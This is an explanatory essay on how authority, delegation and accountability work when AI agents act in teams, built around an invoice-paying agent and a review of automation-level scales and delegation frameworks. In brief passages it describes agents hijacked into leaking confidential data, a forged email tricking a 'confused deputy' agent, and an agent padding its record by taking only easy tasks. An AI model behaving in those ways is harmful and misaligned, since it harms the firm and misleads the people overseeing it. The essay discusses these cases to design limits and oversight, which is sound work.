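# AI agents as team members: authority, roles and accountability between people and machines

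## What changes when AI moves from advising a team to acting in it

A human-AI team is a group in which at least one person and at least one AI system depend on each other's work to reach a common goal. In most of the teams that researchers have studied, the AI gives advice, such as a label for an image or a possible diagnosis, and a person decides what to do and does it. This arrangement is called decision support. More recently, firms have begun to use AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions towards a goal over many steps. Agents built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, can read documents, operate other software and send messages. Some companies already include them on their organisation charts.

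Suppose a packaging supplier bills a firm for 1,200 cartons at £4 each, but the warehouse's delivery note shows only 1,000. A decision-support system would point out the mismatch to a clerk and suggest paying £4,000. An agent would pay the £4,000, write to the supplier about the other 200 cartons and close the file. Both systems calculate the same amount, but the agent pays it before anyone in the firm has checked it.

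*Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming* (Lou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the difference between advising and acting to uncertainty. A person can inspect a single recommendation before anything happens, but an agent chooses and revises its steps as it works, so nobody can list them all in advance. Its explanations read fluently whether or not the evidence supports them, and a software update, a changed instruction or a new tool can change how it behaves. The argument is conceptual, and an invoice agent with tight limits would have much less freedom than the paper describes, but even a narrow agent can send the wrong letter and then act on the reply.

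### Authority, responsibility and accountability

Authority is the recognised right to decide something, or to direct others, within stated limits. Responsibility is the duty to see that something is done properly, or the blame when it goes wrong. Accountability means having to explain an outcome and bear its consequences, such as a sanction or a bill for damages. A clerk who pays invoices by hand has all three, because she is allowed to release the payment, ought to get it right, and answers to the finance manager if the firm overpays.

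When AI acts in a team, a worker can easily lose authority over a decision but remain accountable for it. Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, interviewed 16 workers in the United States about AI systems they used on the job. The six doctors kept the final say over a diagnosis and answered for it. For the five finance workers, automated underwriting software approved or refused a loan, and the banker then had to explain the decision to the customer. For the remaining five, software scheduled shifts or made recommendations that became the expected course of action. Lee and colleagues use the term "accountability-authority asymmetry" for cases where a worker still answers for an outcome after authority over it has shifted to the AI. Sixteen interviews cannot show how common this is, but they suggest that it doesn't take very advanced AI, since the study's definition of an AI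 system included rule-based software.

*Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) argues that an organisation's rules can give a machine's output authority, even though the machine does not hold authority as a person in a post does. If a firm's rule is that every invoice marked "valid" joins the overnight payment run, then software that marks an invoice "valid" causes the supplier to be paid, whatever the software is called. But in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013) argue that only people are accountable for the consequences and only people decide how much authority a machine gets.

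### Levels of automation and their critics

The usual way to describe how much a machine does on its own comes from work on undersea robots. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed how a human operator and a computer could divide the work of controlling a distant mechanical arm, and set out ten levels of automation. On one MIT system from those years, the operator could store commands for taking a nut off a bolt, let the computer run them, and take back control by pulling on the stick.

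In the wording that later became standard, the person does everything at level 1. At levels 2 to 4 the computer offers a full set of options, then a short list, then a single recommendation. At level 5 it carries out its recommendation if the person approves. At level 6 the person has a limited time to veto before the computer goes ahead. At level 7 the computer acts and then always reports. At level 8 it reports only if asked, and at level 9 only if it decides to. At level 10 it acts without involving the person.

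For the carton invoice, the step from level 5 to level 6 matters most, because it changes what happens when the clerk does nothing. If she is at lunch, the supplier waits for payment at level 5 but gets paid at level 6.

A single number doesn't show how an agent's autonomy can vary within a task, though. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits the work into four stages, each with its own level of automation: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The invoice agent might read and match every document without human help and recommend a payment, but have no power to release it. A useful description of such an agent's autonomy therefore has to specify the stage.

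Newer scales for AI agents tend to describe roles. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), by Feng and colleagues, names its five levels after the user's remaining job: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An operator directs everything, and an observer can only watch. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for companies that build their own agents, has adopted these levels and calls for stricter governance at higher ones. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions, also lists an older scale based on the AI's role. Both scales include a "consultant", but in the older one this is the AI, which contributes only when a person calls on it. In the scale by Feng and colleagues it is the person, whom the agent asks for advice while it runs the job. Two firms could therefore both report a "consultant" arrangement when a person is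 in charge at one and an agent is running the job at the other.

In *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, Dekker and Woods (2002) criticized the habit of listing what "men are better at" and what "machines are better at" and dividing the work to match. This treats people and machines as interchangeable, as if a task could pass from one to the other without changing the work around it. Dekker and Woods argue that automation changes what people do and forces them to adapt their skills. For example, once an agent matches all the routine invoices, the clerk sees only the disputes, and she may slowly lose the sense of what a normal bill from each supplier looks like, which she needs to handle those disputes.

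Bradshaw and colleagues add that "autonomy" can mean either being able to do a job unaided or being permitted to. NASA's early Mars rovers had capabilities that a large team of engineers never let them fully use, because so much would have been lost if they failed. The opposite mistake is to give a machine more freedom than its competence justifies. A single scale of autonomy has no obvious place for either case.

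*Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a US National Academies report concerned mainly with military teams, relays a defence of the scales by the researchers David Kaber and Mica Endsley. They reply that the levels give "semi-autonomous" a definite meaning, can change from moment to moment, and help to predict how well a person keeps track of what is going on. Studies of the levels also identified what researchers call the lumberjack effect, in which more automation gives better results while all is well but can leave people less able to recover when it fails. Parasuraman and colleagues had themselves written that automation changes human activity and does not merely supplant it, so the two sides disagree less than it sounds. The levels seem sound enough as a description of one person and one machine sharing one function, but they are much less help with rank. No level covers an agent that gets conflicting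 orders from two managers, or one that gives orders itself.

### Formal and real authority

The economists Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Their model has a principal (the person or body on whose behalf someone acts) and a subordinate who proposes projects. The principal can always overrule the subordinate, but looking into a proposal takes time. If she knows nothing about the alternatives, her best move is to rubber-stamp the proposal, because her own pick might be worse.

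In symbols, let E be the chance that the principal informs herself and e the chance that the subordinate does. Let B be her gain from the option she would have chosen, and α (above 0 and at most 1) the share of that gain she can expect from the option the subordinate prefers. Her expected payoff is

E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − (her cost of looking into things).

A subordinate can have real authority over decisions that a superior formally makes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a finance manager must approve every invoice but has time to look into only 5 in 100, while the invoice agent finds a workable answer for 95 in 100. If the manager accepts the agent's proposals for the invoices left unexamined, the agent effectively decides 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%, of all invoices.

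Aghion and Tirole list conditions that shift real authority to subordinates, including overload, urgency and having several superiors. An office that buys an agent to process more invoices faster will face at least the first two. The same worry lies behind a question that *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* leaves open, which is how to prevent "meaningless approvals". In Aghion and Tirole's model, however, giving up formal authority also has a benefit, because a subordinate whom nobody can overrule works harder to find good projects, and it is hard to see an equivalent in software. The loss of control does carry over, since it requires only an overloaded principal and a subordinate whose proposals sometimes differ from what the principal wants. An agent tuned to close files quickly would be such a subordinate.

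### Three directions of delegation

Delegation means handing over a task together with some authority to carry it out. People mostly delegate to those below them in a hierarchy. When a team includes AI agents, a person can delegate to an AI, and an AI can delegate to another AI or to a person. Tomašev and colleagues have proposed a framework for delegation in which an AI can either assign a task or receive one.

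The finance manager delegates to the invoice agent when she lets it pay any bill under £5,000 that matches the paperwork. Even this simple case gets harder in a group. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (2026), a study of an agent that works inside teams, points out that a team's agent may be subject to overlapping chains of command, whereas ordinary single-user software takes instructions from one person. If the clerk tells the agent to pay and the manager tells it to wait, someone needs to have decided beforehand whose instruction it should follow.

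Delegation from AI to AI begins when the invoice agent splits up its work. It becomes a lead agent, giving one agent the scanned documents to read, having another check bank details and a third draft letters, and collecting the results. The manager authorised one agent and now has four acting for her, three of which she may never have heard of. The lead agent decides which agents work within the limits she set, so the remark by Bradshaw and colleagues that only people decide how authority passes to machines no longer describes this arrangement very well.

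In the remaining direction, the agent asks the clerk to telephone the supplier about the 200 missing cartons. The same wording could be an escalation, which passes a decision up to someone with more authority, or an assignment, which sends work down to someone who has to do it. Which one it is depends on whether the clerk can say no and what happens to her if she does.

People disagree about how far an agent should go in acting within a team. In *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'*, one participant said of giving feedback, "this is a manager thing", and another would "really really dislike" career feedback from any agent. A third, a manager, could see some good in an agent that spoke up in the team chat about the manager's own conduct when no colleague dared to. These are only a few people from one deployment, but the manager was more open to an agent's criticism than the other two, despite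 having authority to lose.

### The invoice agent in four positions

The same software can hold very different ranks in the same office. The table gives one plausible set of rules for each.

| The agent's position | Who decides | Who can override | Who checks | Who answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser | The clerk, invoice by invoice | The clerk, by ignoring the advice; the finance manager above her | The clerk, before payment | The clerk, to the finance manager |
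| Subordinate | The agent, for matching bills under £5,000; the finance manager for the rest | The finance manager, who can stop payments or change the limit | The clerk, from a sample, after payment | The finance manager, who set the limit |
| Peer | The agent or the clerk, depending on the kind of case | Each can hold the other's payment; the finance manager breaks ties | Each checks the other | The clerk for her own decisions; the finance manager for the agent's; unclear for joint ones |
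| Manager | The agent, on who does which work and by when | The finance director; the clerks can only appeal | The agent checks the clerks; the director checks the agent | The clerks for their work; the director for the agent's instructions |

When the agent is an adviser, the clerk reads the delivery note, sees that the warehouse counted 1,000 cartons, and pays £4,000 herself. An agent acting as a subordinate isn't allowed to pay this bill because the paperwork doesn't match, so it escalates. If the supplier had correctly billed £4,000, the agent would have paid without human involvement. The clerk's check would then have come after the payment instead of before it, when she might have seen the payment in a sample the following week.

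When the agent and the clerk are peers, they need a way to settle disagreements. If the supplier's bank details changed overnight, the agent might hold the payment as a possible fraud, while the clerk knows that the supplier has just switched banks. Under a fixed hierarchy, whoever ranks higher decides. Under shifting authority, somebody has to write a rule beforehand that sets out which of them is better placed to judge this kind of case. With the agent as manager, the missing cartons become a task with a deadline in the clerk's queue, and how fast she clears it affects her rating.

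In any of these positions, an AI's real authority can differ from its formal authority. A clerk who has to approve 300 AI recommendations in a day is in practice delegating decisions to a subordinate, even if the procedure manual calls the AI an adviser. She is still blamed as if it had only advised her.

### What researchers have counted as a team

Most research on human-AI teams is about AI as an adviser. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026) classified 54 experiments from 53 papers, using categories that psychologists had built for human teams. Two of these categories are managing, which means directing others with authority over them, and advising, which means helping others without that authority. AI advised in 32 of the experiments and managed in 2, while people advised in 4 and managed in 20. The most common set-up by far was one person with one AI.

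Hughes and Habli sorted the experiments by how members depended on each other, whether they could swap roles, who led and how they communicated, and found five main types. In the largest, the "AI assistant" type with 18 experiments, the AI makes a suggestion and a person makes the final decision. In 11 more, three or more members with different roles work closely together and share the lead. In another 6, one person, usually in charge, works with one AI on a task that neither can finish alone. In the last two types, with 4 and 3 experiments, people and AI do the same job side by side, often in video games. Hughes and Habli find it hard to say how the assistant type differs from using a tool. If a team must include an AI that has distinct abilities and that people see as a teammate, 25 of the 54 experiments don't count as teams.

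The word "team" does little to distinguish the types. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Team Label, Different Evidence*, read 86 papers in full and found that 14 of the 27 about one person and one AI used team or collaboration terms. Only 20 of the 86 specified who could see the AI's output, which readers need to know to judge who could have caught a mistake. They chose the papers to cover varied arrangements, so these shares are not estimates for the whole field. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming*, reviewed 133 studies with human participants and found little on how teams form or improve over the long run.

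The National Academies use a stricter test, under which team members share a goal, hold roles and depend on one another. A soldier relies on a helmet, but the helmet is not a team member by this test. An AI system can be one, though the National Academies committee did not take this to mean that the system has equal authority or responsibility. The committee said the field generally accepts that a person should be in charge, both for ethical reasons and because people work better when they stay engaged.

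That consensus formed around systems that mostly advised, and people now hold four main views about what rank AI should have. The first is that AI should stay a tool. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman prefers to call such systems "supertools" rather than teammates, so that nobody forgets whose goals they serve. The second is that agents should be allowed to act, but as subordinates in a human chain of command, with set limits and a named person above them. The third is that authority should move between people and AI with the task, depending on who is better placed at the time. The fourth, and most permissive, is that AI agents can manage other agents and in some cases people. Supporters of these views disagree about whether people or AI divide work better, whether people in a busy office can maintain authority over an AI subordinate, how well AI supervises other agents and human workers,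 and who is accountable when the team fails.

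## The view that AI should stay a tool

People who think AI should stay a tool object to calling it a teammate or co-worker, and most also object to giving it rank. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of six decades of ideas about people working with computers, traces the dispute to the 1960s, when J. C. R. Licklider described the computer as a future colleague and Douglas Engelbart wanted machines that augment what people can do. In the 1990s, the computer scientists Ben Shneiderman and Pattie Maes debated whether people should operate software directly or hand tasks to "interface agents". *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) places today's AI agents in the same line, along with Clippy, the Microsoft assistant that frustrated its users.

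The tool view claims that a machine cannot be a teammate, that calling it one does harm, and that it should hold no authority. The first claim is about what machines are, the second is about effects, and the third is about what is right, so they need different evidence. A person can also accept one without the others. For example, someone might consider a search dog a good teammate and still not want it in charge of the search.

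### Shneiderman's case for supertools

The ten levels of automation form a single scale, so a designer who takes them literally has to give up human control to automate more. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, treats control and automation as two separate scales. A bicycle has a lot of human control and little automation. An airbag has the reverse, because nobody could react in time. A phone camera has a lot of both, since it sets the focus and exposure itself but lets the user preview the picture and tap a different focus point.

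Shneiderman's fullest example is a pump that gives morphine to hospital patients. A plain drip delivers a fixed dose. A more automated pump could choose the dose from sensor readings, but the sensors can't measure how much pain the patient feels. A pump with a trigger lets the patient decide but risks an overdose, so it needs a lock that blocks another dose for six to ten minutes. In the design Shneiderman prefers, the patient squeezes a trigger, software adjusts the dose to the patient and the disease, and staff in a control centre monitor hundreds of pumps and review their records.

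In a book chapter that Engadget republished, Shneiderman argues that "teammate" is the wrong model for such devices. Computers are never liable or accountable, so people need to know that they are in charge. Shneiderman adds that designers who think of a computer as a teammate tend to copy human abilities and neglect what computers do better. One team built a rescue robot that sent its operator text messages describing what its camera picked up, when the picture itself would have given the operator more information, faster. Shneiderman also thinks that creative work comes from people, however powerful their instruments. The chapter's examples of "supertools" range from telescopes to the Bloomberg terminal, which displays financial data.

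### Whether a machine can be a teammate

In a 2007 paper about robots, Victoria Groom and Clifford Nass made the best-known case that AI can't be a teammate. According to *Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities* (McCarthy, 2024), they required teammates to share mental models (compatible pictures of the task and of each other's part in it), share a goal, put the group's needs before their own, see their dependence on one another as good, know and fulfil their roles, and trust each other. Groom and Nass argued that robots lack humanlike mental models and a sense of self, and that human teams would therefore reject them.

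Some of these requirements are hard to apply to software. An invoice agent can fulfil a role, and the firm can check whether it does. But it isn't clear that the agent has any needs of its own to put second. If it has none, it either meets that requirement automatically or can never meet it.

The usual reply is to define a teammate by what it does. McCarthy describes a lower bar, under which a system counts as a teammate if it decides or acts within a set domain, copes with new problems, and can coordinate and cooperate with others. The National Academies' test of shared goals, roles and mutual dependence is also mostly functional. Some researchers use teams of people and animals as their model. A handler and a bomb-detection dog don't think alike, and the dog is useful largely because it can do something the handler can't.

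McCarthy also reports a complaint that supporters of the tool view confuse "teammates of humans" with "human teammates". The complaint seems fair against Sarkar (2023). *Enough With "Human-AI Collaboration"* uses the test of whether AI behaves "in all important respects" as a human collaborator does, which a dog would also fail, though it can be a teammate of humans. Sarkar's answer for AI was "almost certainly 'no'", partly because language models learned from text alone. Sarkar expected this to change, and models that also take in images and sound are now common.

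Lou and colleagues point to a difference between human teammates and AI agents that better models might not remove. Humans can also be unpredictable, but shared norms and accountability restrain them, and an AI agent is not bound in the same way. A clerk writing to a supplier, for example, knows that she may have to apologise if her letter is rude.

In *Do We Collaborate With What We Design?*, Evans, Robbins and Bryson (2023) argue that collaborators are of similar standing, or at least behave as if they were, with comparable capacities for intentional action or moral responsibility. A machine may have considerable freedom in how it pursues its goals, but at least one person always chooses those goals. They call this relationship "heteronomy", meaning roughly that the machine is governed from outside. The person who chose the goals may also want something different from what the person working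 beside the machine wants. Employers will probably own and run most workplace AI "co-workers", so Evans and colleagues class workplace AI as an extension of capital rather than labour.

Employees also pursue ends that somebody else chose, as the clerk does when she buys cartons for the firm. But she has purposes of her own and can refuse an order or resign, which is presumably why her position differs from the agent's. An agent that sets its own intermediate goals is a harder case for Evans and colleagues. If the manager asks the agent to close files quickly, and it decides to do so by wearing suppliers down with reminders, a person chose the end only in a rather thin sense.

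The claim about AI's nature therefore depends on the definition of "teammate". An AI agent can be a teammate in the functional sense and still not be a peer in the sense that matters to Evans and colleagues. Deciding whether the agent is a teammate doesn't settle what it should be allowed to decide. A handler who searches every bag the dog picks out has let the dog decide which bags to search, whether or not the dog counts as a teammate.

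### Whether calling it a teammate does harm

The claim about effects concerns how people behave, and its supporters rely heavily on examples. Shneiderman quotes Groom and Nass as writing that "robots fail as teammates", because the word "teammate" leads people to expect a human role and they react badly when the robot can't fill it. Lionel Robert of the University of Michigan, whom Shneiderman also cites, warns that human-like robots can lead users to become attached to them and to expect a responsibility the robots cannot bear.

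There is some experimental evidence that the framing matters. In *Can computers be teammates?*, Nass, Fogg and Moon (1996) told some of their 56 participants that they and a computer depended on each other for the result. These participants saw themselves as part of a team with the computer and were more open to its influence. This openness may help when the computer is right, but it is a problem when the computer is wrong. The experiment is small and old, and it varied what people believed about their dependence on the computer, not just what the computer was called. Researchers have since directly tested the effect of labelling AI a "tool" or an "employee".

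Shneiderman uses "Nass's fallacy" for the argument that because people respond socially to computers, designers should make computers social. Most of the experiments in this line of research never compared the human-like design with a good design of another kind. This criticism of the inference seems right to me, but it leaves open which design would work better.

Sarkar focuses on a different group, the people who label the examples AI systems learn from. Some in Kenya earned less than $2 an hour working on ChatGPT's toxicity filters. Sarkar argues that "collaboration" with AI is really collaboration with these workers at a distance, and that using the word credits the machine with their work. But calling AI a "tool" leaves them out too, and Sarkar accepts that changing the term won't solve the problem.

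Avoiding the word "teammate" may also do little to change how users think. McCarthy cites evidence that people attribute minds and intentions to machines with little prompting, and advises designers to assume that users will see AI as a teammate whatever they call it. *Anthropomorphic cueing, social evaluation, and threat in stated willingness to collaborate* distinguishes the cues that invite a human interpretation from the interpretation a user makes, and a firm controls only the cues. Shneiderman's complaint is about designers, not users who call their computers teammates, and the rescue robot is at least a concrete example of it.

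Calling AI a tool can also create risks. In *155th NOTE on Human-Centered AI*, Shneiderman recounts an exchange with a researcher named Shah, who agrees that AI is a tool but thinks that "just a tool" may understate the practical stakes. Shah points out that a hammer doesn't change what its users believe they know. A finance manager who thinks of the invoice agent as office equipment might never ask what it should be forbidden to do, although she would ask this about a new clerk.

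### Whether AI should hold no authority

The claim about right rests mainly on responsibility. The argument is that if a computer can't answer for a decision, a person who can should make it. But Shneiderman's examples include machines that make decisions. Airbags and pacemakers act without human approval, which he accepts if their makers design them extremely carefully, test them extensively and keep monitoring them in use. He also warns against excessive human control and approves of locks that prevent deadly mistakes by people. The morphine pump is a tool that can override its user, since it blocks a patient's request for too much.

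A more defensible version of the claim is that machines should decide only within limits that people have set and tested, and for which someone is accountable. Even then, avoiding the word "authority" can hide who or what holds it. The underwriting software described in Lee and colleagues' interviews had authority over loans even though it had no job title.

The Boeing 737 MAX shows how dangerous hidden authority can be. Its flight-control software, MCAS, could act on a reading from one sensor. According to Shneiderman, the designers believed that the system could not fail, left it out of the user manual and did not train pilots to switch to manual override. He rightly presents this as excessive automation, but Boeing had also given software control over part of the flight without telling the pilots, who were formally in command. A plain statement of what MCAS was allowed to do would have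 helped them.

Supporters of the tool view can reply that this is what they want to prevent, and that a well-designed supertool leaves real authority with its user. But it is unclear whether anyone can build one for the work that agents now do. Critics whom McCarthy cites say that the usual examples, such as cameras, satellite navigation and surgical robots, are too simple. A photographer can judge a picture at a glance, but an agent's plan may run to dozens of steps, some of which depend on replies that haven't arrived yet. Shneiderman himself says that staying vigilant when one seldom has to act is an open problem, and that the field still needs objective measures of control.

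### The tool view of language-model agents

Recent authors who apply this view to language-model agents mostly defend the claim about right. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) opposes systems that can write and run their own code beyond limits set in advance, because that freedom could let them override human control. In one of its examples, hijacking, an outsider instructs an agent to send out confidential information, which can then be used to damage the user's reputation or finances and to find further victims. The paper recommends semi-autonomous systems instead. Its position is much more permissive than Shneiderman's, since it would seem to allow an agent that pays matching invoices unprompted but can't extend its own powers.

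*Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) moves further towards the other side and accepts the teammate metaphor, provided that people remain the final authority. Shneiderman still prefers to treat AI as a tool. In his note on a keynote talk from March 2026, he proposes that instead of holding a conversation, users start with a request in ordinary language and work with a control panel beside it.

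The carton invoice would follow a rule that McCarthy quotes from Shneiderman and the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley: "preview first, select and initiate, then manage execution". The software reads the documents and prepares a payment of £4,000 and a letter about the missing 200 cartons. The clerk sees both next to the delivery note, makes any changes and presses the button. The software then makes the payment and sends the letter under her name. Shneiderman's design principles add a progress display, actions that the user can reverse, and a report on completion. A log lets the finance manager trace any mistake. This differs from decision support because the software makes the payment and sends the letter itself, but only after the clerk tells it to.

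Jakob Nielsen, writing on UX Tigers, would question how much of this control is useful. He separates deciding to start a task from judging how to do it, and suspects that people will increasingly make results worse when they interfere with how it is done. On that view, the clerk should choose which invoices to process and leave the matching to the AI. Herrmann (2026), in *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI*, regards control over AI as a psychological need as well as a safeguard, which supports the tool view. But he also observes that the idea of AI as a powerful tool mainly concerns the individual user and neglects the organisation. A well-designed screen helps the clerk with her invoice, but it doesn't help her decide what to do when the warehouse disputes the count and purchasing still wants the supplier paid.

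Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, argue that agents need more than a human in the loop and divide oversight into auditing afterwards, monitoring in real time and steering. They title their conclusion "Living with delegation" and so take for granted the delegation that a strict supporter of the tool view would like to avoid.

Avoiding rubber-stamping takes time. If the firm receives 1,000 invoices a day and the clerk spends one minute previewing each, the work takes almost 17 hours, or more than two people's working days. She could release the 900 routine ones as a batch, but that would be rubber-stamping. If the firm wants bills paid overnight, when nobody is there to approve them, it has to let the agent pay them on its own.

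## The view that AI agents should be subordinates in a human chain of command

People who want AI agents to be subordinates think an agent can hold a role and act without asking about each step, provided that every power it has traces back to a person who granted it and can take it away. For example, a firm that lets its agent pay bills overnight can decide beforehand which bills the agent may pay, how much it may spend and who answers for the result. If the agent pays a supplier £3,000 overnight, it can do so only because the finance manager lets it pay matching bills under £5,000, and she can cut that limit to zero the next morning.

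*HAIF* (Bara, 2026), a set of working rules for teams of people and AI, starts from the principle that every AI output has a named human owner. Without one, a team reviewing a failure finds nobody responsible for it, and people learn to dodge blame instead of fixing the problem. The owner still faces the harder question of how much work to hand over to the AI. Bara has tried the rules only on an illustrative scenario, and field tests are still to come.

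### What delegation hands over

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework by researchers at Google DeepMind, gives the most detailed answer. It defines intelligent delegation as a series of decisions about who does which task that also transfer authority, responsibility and accountability, set roles and boundaries, make the intent clear and establish trust between the parties. Splitting up a job is only part of this. If the finance manager tells the agent to deal with June's packaging bills, she has assigned a task. To delegate it fully, she also has to give the agent power to release payments, limit that power, settle who answers for mistakes and explain what she wants from the result, such as prompt payment or good relations with the supplier.

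The accountability part of this definition is hard to apply when the delegate is software. If only people can be accountable, the manager can pass down the task and some authority but not the accountability. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem when they note that delegation between people ties authority to responsibility, and that delegation to AI still needs some equivalent.

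They list eleven features of a task that should affect how someone delegates it, including its complexity, its duration, the harm a failure would do and how much success is a matter of taste. Two matter most for deciding how much freedom a subordinate should have: verifiability, which is how easily and cheaply someone can check the result, and reversibility, which is how far someone can undo the effects. The table applies both to the invoice office.

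| | Easy to undo | Hard to undo |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to check** | Matching bills to delivery notes: the agent acts and the clerk samples its work later | Paying into a supplier's new bank account: the agent pays only after someone has telephoned the supplier |
| **Hard to check** | Drafting a letter about a dispute: the agent drafts and the clerk reads before sending | Signing a year's supply contract: a person decides |

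The framework handles hard-to-check tasks through "contract-first decomposition". The delegator hands over a task only if someone can verify the outcome precisely, and otherwise keeps splitting it until each part can be verified that way. For example, the delegator would have to split "sort out the carton dispute" into tasks such as "find out how many cartons the warehouse signed for". This works well for facts and sums, but less well for a letter that has to keep the supplier's goodwill, because splitting a letter into sentences doesn't let anyone check its tone.

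The response to a failure also depends on whether the task is reversible. If the agent that reads scanned documents misses a page, the lead agent can give the job to another agent. If a critical and irreversible task goes wrong, the framework calls for an immediate stop or an escalation to a person. For small, predictable jobs, it lets the delegator skip most of the procedures, since negotiating and checking could take more effort than the job is worth.

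An agent can also earn more freedom. Under "graduated authority", an agent with a short or poor record faces caps on the value of its transactions and compulsory oversight, while one with a good record works with little intervention. Bara similarly proposes tiers of autonomy, with measurable criteria for moving an agent up or down. But records can mislead. Tomašev and colleagues point out that an agent could build a reputation by accepting only easy, low-risk tasks. An invoice agent's record may mislead even without such a strategy, because paying 5,000 routine bills correctly shows very little about how the agent would handle its first disputed one.

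*Intelligent AI Delegation* is a proposal rather than an experiment. It covers more than hierarchies, and favours open markets in which agents and people bid for tasks under automatically enforced contracts. An office with one manager and four agents would have little need for a market. The useful parts for such an office are the two features above and some older ideas about how organisations work.

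### Span of control, authority gradient and zone of indifference

Span of control is the number of subordinates one manager can supervise effectively. Tomašev and colleagues ask how many AI agents a human expert can oversee without becoming too tired or missing too many errors. They expect the answer to depend on the task and on how much reliability the firm is willing to pay for.

The number of agents a manager can supervise depends on how many questions they refer to her and how long each takes to answer. As a rough calculation, if the finance manager has two hours a day for her agents and each refers six five-minute questions to her, she can supervise four. If each refers only two, she can supervise 12. But an agent may ask fewer questions because it makes fewer mistakes or because it fails to notice when it should ask, and her timesheet would be the same in either case. To tell the difference,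 she has to check work the agents didn't refer to her, which uses up some of the two hours. Bara adds that checking AI output takes the skills of a firm's most experienced people, whose time the firm was hoping to save.

The term "authority gradient" comes from aviation and describes a gap in rank, experience or ability wide enough to hinder communication. A senior person may overestimate what a junior one knows and give instructions that are too vague. The junior may notice a mistake and keep quiet. Both can happen with AI. A capable lead agent may hand a weaker agent a task too hard for it, and a model that has learned to please people and follow instructions may be slow to challenge a bad request.

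The framework recommends a steeper authority gradient for irreversible tasks, but those are also the tasks where an unspoken objection does the most harm. The best solution is probably to separate the right to act from the right to speak. The invoice agent could have no power to pay into a changed bank account but still have a standing duty to report anything odd about it.

A subordinate's zone of indifference is the range of instructions they carry out without thinking critically about them. Every working organisation relies on it, since a clerk who questioned each request would get nothing done. According to Tomašev and colleagues, training and system instructions fix this zone in current AI systems, and a model complies with anything that doesn't trigger a hard prohibition. In a chain of agents, this lets a small misunderstanding pass through many agents unchecked. Suppose the manager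 asks for the packaging backlog to be gone before the audit. Because each instruction looks harmless to the agent that receives it, the lead agent tells the others to close all open packaging files, and the agent that writes letters tells the supplier that the firm considers the matter of the 200 missing cartons settled.

The proposed remedy is "dynamic cognitive friction", which means that an agent should recognise when a request breaks no rule but is ambiguous enough in context that it should challenge the delegator or ask a person. The proposal describes the desired behaviour but includes no method for producing it, and an agent with too much friction would use up the manager's two hours early in the day.

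### How much of an instruction survives

Simple arithmetic shows why long chains are a problem. Suppose that each handover preserves what the person meant 95% of the time, that mistakes at different handovers are independent, and that nobody corrects them later. After n handovers, the chance that the instruction still means what the person intended is 0.95ⁿ. For five handovers this is

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.77,

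or about 77%. For ten it is about 60%. To keep 95% over five handovers, each would have to be faithful about 99% of the time.

The 95% figure is invented, but the calculation shows the tradeoff between span of control and lost intent. If the manager can supervise only five agents, and each agent can direct only five more, she can reach 125 agents in three handovers, with an 86% chance that a given instruction arrives intact. A wider span would shorten the chain, but she would have to supervise more agents than she can keep track of.

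Instructions are passed on more faithfully when each delegate repeats them back in its own words. If the delegator catches half of the misreadings this way, each handover becomes 97.5% faithful and five of them preserve about 88%. The gain could be smaller if all the agents run on the same model, because a delegator that would have misread the instruction in the same way won't notice the error. Passing along the manager's original words with each new instruction would be a simple extra safeguard.

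Progress reports have to travel back up the same chain. The manager and the lead agent may both be unable to observe an agent three levels down directly. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that each agent monitor the one below it and send a signed report upwards, so that a delegator mostly checks how well its delegate checks others. The person at the top then depends on reports about reports, and the researchers also suggest that an outside body certify each agent's monitoring.

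### Authority that shrinks down the chain

Limits on permissions can contain the damage when an instruction goes wrong. Under what computer-security specialists call privilege attenuation, an agent that passes on part of a task can grant only the powers that part needs. For example, if the finance manager sets up a chain of agents to spend part of a packaging budget, each agent can give the next only the spending power its part of the task needs.

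| Who holds the authority | Spending limit | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Finance manager | £50,000 | All of the firm's packaging in June |
| Lead agent | £10,000 | Cartons and tape from approved suppliers in June |
| Ordering agent | £4,000 | Cartons from one supplier this week |
| Sample agent | £200 | One order of samples today |

If the ordering agent finds a good batch of cartons for £4,500, it has to ask the lead agent, which can approve up to £10,000 and can raise the ordering agent's limit. For a £12,000 batch, the lead agent has to ask the manager. If the lead agent then says she has agreed, the ordering agent has only a report of her approval, so for a large sum the payment system should check that she actually gave it.

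A rule that no delegate can hold more than its delegator isn't quite enough. The lead agent could give three agents £10,000 each without breaking it, and together they could spend £30,000. It also has to subtract what it gives away. If L is its limit, s is what it spends itself, and l₁, l₂ and so on are the limits it passes on, then

s + l₁ + l₂ + … ≤ L.

Having given £4,000 to the ordering agent, the lead agent has £6,000 left to spend or assign.

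Permissions can also restrict what an agent does with data, for example by letting it read certain rows of a database but change none of them. Tomašev and colleagues would give agents standing permission for routine, reversible work, but in high-stakes fields they would grant access only for the duration of a task that needs it, with human approval where appropriate. They worry about the "confused deputy", an agent with valid credentials that an outsider tricks into misusing them. A forged email from the carton supplier could trick the ordering agent in this way. The limit wouldn't stop the fraud, but the firm would lose at most £4,000. They also propose an automatic "circuit breaker" that would cancel an agent's permissions, and those of every agent below it, if it starts to behave strangely.

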